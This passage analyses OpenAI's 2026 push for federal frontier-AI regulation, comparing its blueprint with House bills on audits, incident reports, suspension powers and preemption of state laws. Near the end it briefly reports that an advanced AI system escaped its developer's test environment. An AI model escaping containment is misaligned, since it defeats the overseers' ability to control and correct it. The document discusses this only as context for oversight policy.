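OpenAI still prefers federal rules. Lehane wrote in September that he would rather have Congress require independent technical assessments, because Congress could set consistent standards for the assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. But he also wrote that, until Congress acts, states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar". That is close to what Wiener told Kwon in 2024. It contradicts Kwon's claim that California should not regulate frontier models while there was no federal law, which was the part of his argument that mattered most for SB 1047.

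Models became far more capable between 2024 and 2026, which could be a good reason for a company to change its mind, but it also strengthens Kwon's main argument. If frontier models pose more serious threats to national security, judging them takes more of the classified knowledge that only the federal government has. Lehane's explanation for the September endorsements therefore makes sense only if the growing danger of waiting outweighed the disadvantages of acting through the states, a judgment Wiener had made two years earlier. The Hugging Face attack cannot explain the whole change, since OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audits two months before the attack.

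Reverse federalism also weakens the patchwork argument. If a few large states can create a national standard by copying each other, the problem with a patchwork is that the laws differ, and a company can address that by asking each state to match the laws already passed. OpenAI could have tried this in 2024, when no other state had a frontier law that California's could conflict with.

SB 1047 contained all three elements that Lehane now wants in state laws. It also had provisions that he has not endorsed for the states, such as the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. OpenAI could have supported the three elements in 2024 and asked Wiener to remove the provisions it disliked. Wiener might have refused, but he was still amending the bill that August, and he and OpenAI would have been arguing about what it required.

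## Do the federal rules OpenAI backed in 2026 answer the charge?

In June 2026 OpenAI asked Congress to put binding duties on frontier developers, which it had not done in Kwon's letter or its March 2025 filing. In September Lehane backed parts of a House bill that would impose several of those duties. This is the best evidence that developers meant federal rules, because a company using them only as an excuse would have little reason to spell out demanding rules. But OpenAI also asked Congress to override state laws on the same risks, so it may have wanted the federal rules, relief from state laws, or both.

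### The June blueprint

OpenAI made its request in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a nine-page plan dated June 2, six days after the Illinois legislature passed SB 315. The plan would require developers to test their models for severe risks, put safeguards in place and explain why any remaining risk was "appropriately managed". The risks include cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, loss of human control, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. Developers would also have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents, protect unreleased model weights and hire an independent auditor every year. Employees who reported dangers would have legal protection, and companies that broke the rules would face "enforceable consequences".

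OpenAI called the three state laws the foundation for a federal law, "not its endpoint", and its plans for CAISI went well beyond them. Once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. Outside organizations certified by CAISI would also periodically assess developers on matters such as security and the models they use internally.

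In March 2025, OpenAI had proposed a voluntary partnership, with preemption of state laws as a reward for companies that joined. In 2026 it called for compulsory duties instead, and wrote that liability law should not give companies "blanket safe harbors". Congress would override state laws on the same risks "with this comprehensive federal framework in place".

OpenAI put two limits on the evaluations. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

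Suppose CAISI found that a new model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, and recommended holding the model back. The developer could still release it, as long as it published the finding and its response. SB 1047 would have forbidden a release that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and Altman's 2023 licensing plan would have let an agency revoke the developer's license.

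An evaluation without a veto would still have some force. Few companies would want to release a model over a published government warning, which victims' lawyers could later quote in court. The deadline also makes sense, because without one an understaffed agency could hold up every release indefinitely. But a future Congress could make the evaluations meaningless by cutting CAISI's budget, and developers would then release their models on schedule. OpenAI partly addressed this problem by asking for permanent legal status, adequate funding and flexible hiring for CAISI.

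It is less clear when states would lose their laws. OpenAI named no date for the evaluations to begin, and "in place" could mean either that Congress had passed the law or that CAISI had started evaluating models. If passing the law were enough, states could lose their laws years before the evaluations, the main federal safeguard, began.

The blueprint also limited incident reports to "deployed models", so, like SB 53, it would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face seven weeks later, which happened during a test.

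### From a blueprint to a bill

On July 15 Lehane gave a qualified welcome to a draft federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. He called their work "a productive step forward" and said many of the bill's provisions were "worthy of support", but did not say which.

By September 9 Lehane was more urgent, writing that the country needed "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" and that "Congress should act before it adjourns". He added that OpenAI expected to support any law that "materially raises the safety bar", even if the company would have designed it differently. He also went further than the blueprint by calling for governments to agree on safety standards for deciding when AI development should slow down or stop. He did not repeat the blueprint's request for preemption, though he referred readers to the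 document.

Six days later, Lehane told lawmakers at a roundtable in Washington that OpenAI supported parts of Obernolte and Trahan's bill, including its independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The article described this as the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for outside assessments. The blueprint had already asked for one in June, but Lehane was now supporting a bill with a number, a text and sponsors from both parties. Unlike the three bills in Kwon's 2024 letter, this one would put a safety duty on OpenAI. But supporting parts of the bill leaves OpenAI free to lobby against the rest.

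### The two House proposals

Obernolte and Trahan released their first version, the Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft, a text offered for comment but not formally introduced. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered it on June 4, two days after OpenAI's blueprint. The draft's subjects ranged from AI in schools to data center cooling. It also included a 2026 version of the Future of AI Innovation Act, one of the bills OpenAI had endorsed in 2024, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

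The sponsors then separated the frontier safety provisions, revised them and introduced them on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The bill had six sponsors, three from each party. The table compares OpenAI's blueprint with the draft's official summary (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*) and the bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

| | OpenAI's blueprint | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
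|---|---|---|---|
| Government evaluation before release | Required for the most capable models, once CAISI is ready | Not required | Not required |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit, plus periodic technical assessments | Licensed auditors check compliance and whether the safeguards are adequate | Yearly audit; for the largest developers, a licensed assessor also reports on adequacy at least every six months |
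| Reports of serious incidents | Required for deployed models | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Power to stop a model | None for CAISI | None | Commerce secretary can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Penalties | No amounts given | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying a suspension |
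| State laws overridden | Those on the same frontier safety risks | Those specifically regulating the development of AI models | Those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
| Length of preemption | No end date | Three years | No end date |

The FRONTIER Act's requirements for frameworks and yearly audits apply to companies that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A startup that had spent $2 billion but earned only $100 million would have to meet them. Under the three state laws, it would not face the full set of duties, because its yearly revenue would be below $500 million.

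The licensed assessor would judge whether the very largest developers' safeguards were good enough, while the Illinois audits only check whether a company followed its own framework. The assessor's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the assessor found a weakness, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about it. The bill does not directly require the developer to fix the weakness, though the Commerce Department could add that requirement by regulation.

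The power to suspend a model is the bill's strongest provision. The commerce secretary could halt a model's development, internal use or release if it posed an imminent risk of a single incident that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days in most cases. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after finding that the danger still existed. Anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

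OpenAI's blueprint is stricter than the FRONTIER Act in requiring a government evaluation before release, but the bill is stricter in letting the government stop a model, which OpenAI's plan would not let CAISI do. The two could be compatible, since the bill's suspension power is for emergencies and belongs to the secretary rather than CAISI. The Senate is also discussing a duty of care for developers together with a power to block releases, which would conflict more directly with OpenAI's position that CAISI should not have that power.

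### What would happen to the state laws?

The draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating" the development of any AI model, which DLA Piper thought could include all three frontier laws. The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower, covering only rules on developer disclosures, outside audits and incident reports that concern catastrophic risk. States could still enforce their general laws, protect children from AI systems and regulate the businesses that use them. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the preemption clause is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

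Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the bill would impose federal duties on developers as well as limit state laws, but the limits could take effect before the duties. Large developers would have a year after the bill passed to publish their frameworks, and the Commerce Department would have six months to set up a system for incident reports. The preemption clause has no such delay. If it displaced the state laws at once, developers could go for up to a year without a legal duty to keep a published framework. Because the clause bars only "new" obligations, a court might decide that it spares laws already in force, but Trahan's summary suggests that it doesn't.

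Preemption would also cover more companies than the federal duties. The duties apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the preemption clause protects anyone who builds an AI model. Suppose a company trained a biology model with a tenth as many operations, and the model turned out to be good at designing viruses. The bill would not require the company to disclose any safety tests, and states could not require it either, so the bill would work like a moratorium for this company. The Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it.

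The clause leaves states more room than the sponsors' talk of a single standard suggests, because it does not mention laws that forbid the release of a dangerous model or require developers to be able to shut one down. On a plain reading, California could pass those parts of SB 1047 again, although developers would surely argue in court that they conflicted with the federal scheme. OpenAI asked for a broader override. Its blueprint would displace state laws on "the same frontier safety risks", whatever kind of duty they imposed, including a ban on releasing dangerous models.

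### Was the preemption worth it?

A safety group told Roll Call that the June draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI". House Democrats' AI commission complained that it did not "meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought this criticism was misguided because nobody had introduced a stronger federal framework for frontier safety. He still concluded that the draft, as written, would do more harm than good.

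Much of Bullock's article defends well Kwon's claim that the federal government can do this job better. Illinois requires audits, but the developer pays the auditor, and state officials have no explicit power to write detailed rules for audits. Bullock expected auditors to compete for customers by going easy on them. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum standards and revoke the licenses of those that did poor work. He made a similar point about safety frameworks. Elon Musk's company xAI satisfies California's law with a "barebones" document, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one, but the Commerce Department could set a minimum standard.

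Bullock objected to how much state law the draft would override. "Specifically regulating" is a new phrase in preemption law, and he expected courts to consider a state law's practical effect as well as its stated subject. By that test, the draft would almost certainly have displaced a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material and a California law on training data. It might also have displaced laws on children's chatbots, if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. Bullock worried even more about laws that states had not yet written. AI capabilities and risks were growing, states had passed AI laws far more easily than Congress, and the draft would have blocked new state laws on AI development from 2027 through 2029.

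He would have accepted Congress replacing state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports with federal rules on the same subjects. The FRONTIER Act came close to that seven weeks after the draft. The consumer group Public Knowledge had objected to the draft's preemption but supported the bill after the sponsors narrowed it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. In another release from Trahan's office, Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy praised the revision, saying it had "gaps closed, clocks tightened, and new teeth added".

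But the sponsors also dropped the three-year limit. Under the draft, states could have legislated again in 2029 if the federal rules had proved weak or out of date. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would have to persuade Congress to act again, at least on the three subjects the act covers. Bullock's fear that a law written in 2026 would become a permanent limit now applies to fewer state laws, but it is a stronger concern for those laws.

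Supporters can answer that waiting also does harm. On June 12 the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from public use. Bullock thought this showed that without a statute, officials improvise with powers designed for other purposes and the company gets no hearing. The FRONTIER Act would entitle developers to a hearing and to court review of a final order. It would also bar federal officials from restricting a model over imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Suhas Subramanyam, one of the Democratic sponsors, conceded that the bill was "not perfect" but wanted one that could pass this Congress.

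Congress moved more slowly than Lehane wanted. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The FRONTIER Act was referred to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's record of the bill, *US HB9925* (2026), lists no later action.

### Why did OpenAI ask for more?

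OpenAI may have believed all along that frontier developers needed binding federal rules. Altman asked for tests and audits in 2023, mainly for later, more capable models, and by 2026 those models existed. But in 2025 OpenAI asked for a voluntary program and Altman played down even federal standards, which is hard to reconcile with that belief. Perhaps the company thought it could get nothing more from Washington at the time.

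Later events give that excuse some support. Bullock describes a sharp change in the Trump administration after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to attack computer systems. The White House set up a voluntary testing program, and officials considered licensing frontier models much as the government approves new drugs. A company that had always wanted strict rules would ask for more once officials were willing to listen, but so would one that feared licensing and hoped Congress would settle for evaluations that could not block a release.

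State laws provide a simpler explanation for the timing. OpenAI published its blueprint within a week of the Illinois vote, when three large states had passed frontier laws and more might follow. State laws already imposed most of the duties OpenAI proposed, or soon would, so a federal version with preemption would add little work and prevent unexpected new state requirements. The theory that state laws create demand for federal ones predicts this behavior.

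But a wish for relief from state laws doesn't explain the whole blueprint. None of the three state laws requires a government evaluation before release, and a company that wanted only relief could have asked Congress to copy California's law, the lightest of the three. The extra duty may be less of a burden for OpenAI than for its competitors, since OpenAI already let CAISI test its models, but OpenAI still volunteered for it.

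The July attack on Hugging Face cannot have caused the June request, but it helps explain why Lehane was asking by September for disclosure rules that also covered development and testing. The attack also affected Congress, where Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pointed out that an advanced AI system had escaped its developer's test environment that same week. The bill treats any "loss of control" of a frontier model as a reportable incident, even if the developer has not released the model.

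Lehane explained the change by saying that AI was advancing quickly and policy had to keep up. He cited the abilities of Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, and research in which AI agents completed some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. This is a sensible reason to want stronger rules, and it fits his new interest in when development should stop. But capabilities also grew between 2023 and 2025, while OpenAI's requests got weaker, so they cannot be the only cause of the change.

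He also wanted to reduce public opposition to AI, a commercial motive he had described to Politico. In September he wrote that technical leadership "will matter little" if people and governments do not trust AI enough to adopt it. That motive would sustain OpenAI's support for longer than a passing wish to please Congress would, but the motive depends on public opinion staying as it is.

Judging by the dates, the state laws and the new mood in Washington were probably the main causes of the June blueprint, and the attack and the newer models added urgency in September. OpenAI may still be sincere, since a company can believe in a policy for years and push for it only when doing so also serves its interests.

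### Would developers accept a federal floor?

These motives are hard to tell apart while Congress offers duties and preemption together, because nearly all of them lead a developer to accept the package. They would be easier to tell apart if Congress offered the duties alone, because a developer that wanted strong federal safeguards would still get most of what it asked for, while one that mainly wanted relief from state laws would gain nothing.

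Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19. The revision would make the federal rules a minimum standard instead of a maximum, so more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She promised to release the full text later, according to the Targeted News Service copy of her announcement, but had not done so after ten days.

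A federal floor would give Kwon most of what he argued for in 2024, because federal experts would oversee frontier models. It would leave in place the patchwork of state laws he complained about, but today's patchwork would barely matter if the floor were as strict as the July bill. That bill has a shorter reporting deadline than California's law, a yearly audit like Illinois's and heavier penalties than any of the three states' laws. Few existing state duties on those subjects would be stricter, so developers would mainly face some duplicate reports and the chance that a state would demand more later. Supporters of a floor and supporters of a ceiling disagree mainly about whether states should be allowed to demand more.

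Lehane has already set a standard for judging OpenAI's answer. In September he promised to support laws that raise the safety bar, and he warned against letting "the perfect become the enemy of the good". A federal minimum that states could exceed would raise the bar, even if OpenAI would prefer a federal cap on what states can require. If OpenAI campaigned for such a minimum, that would be strong evidence that it wants federal rules for their own sake.

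Opposition would be harder to interpret, because a company can honestly believe that only one government should regulate frontier models, and it may reasonably wait for the full text before endorsing a law. But if OpenAI opposed a strict federal law solely because states could go further, it would be choosing no federal law over the binding rules it asked for in June. The same test applies to Anthropic, whose chief executive proposed in 2025 that a national transparency law could replace state laws on the subject.

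The technology industry has mostly argued publicly for a single set of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would come from extra tax revenue as AI was adopted faster, and Broadband Breakfast noted that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is little use for judging laws that apply to a handful of frontier developers. The association was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted in July as praising the bill, and Broadband Breakfast listed whether it would accept a floor as an open question.

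The current Congress ends in early January 2027. If it has not passed the FRONTIER Act by then, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The next House will have a Democratic majority, which may make a federal floor easier to pass there.
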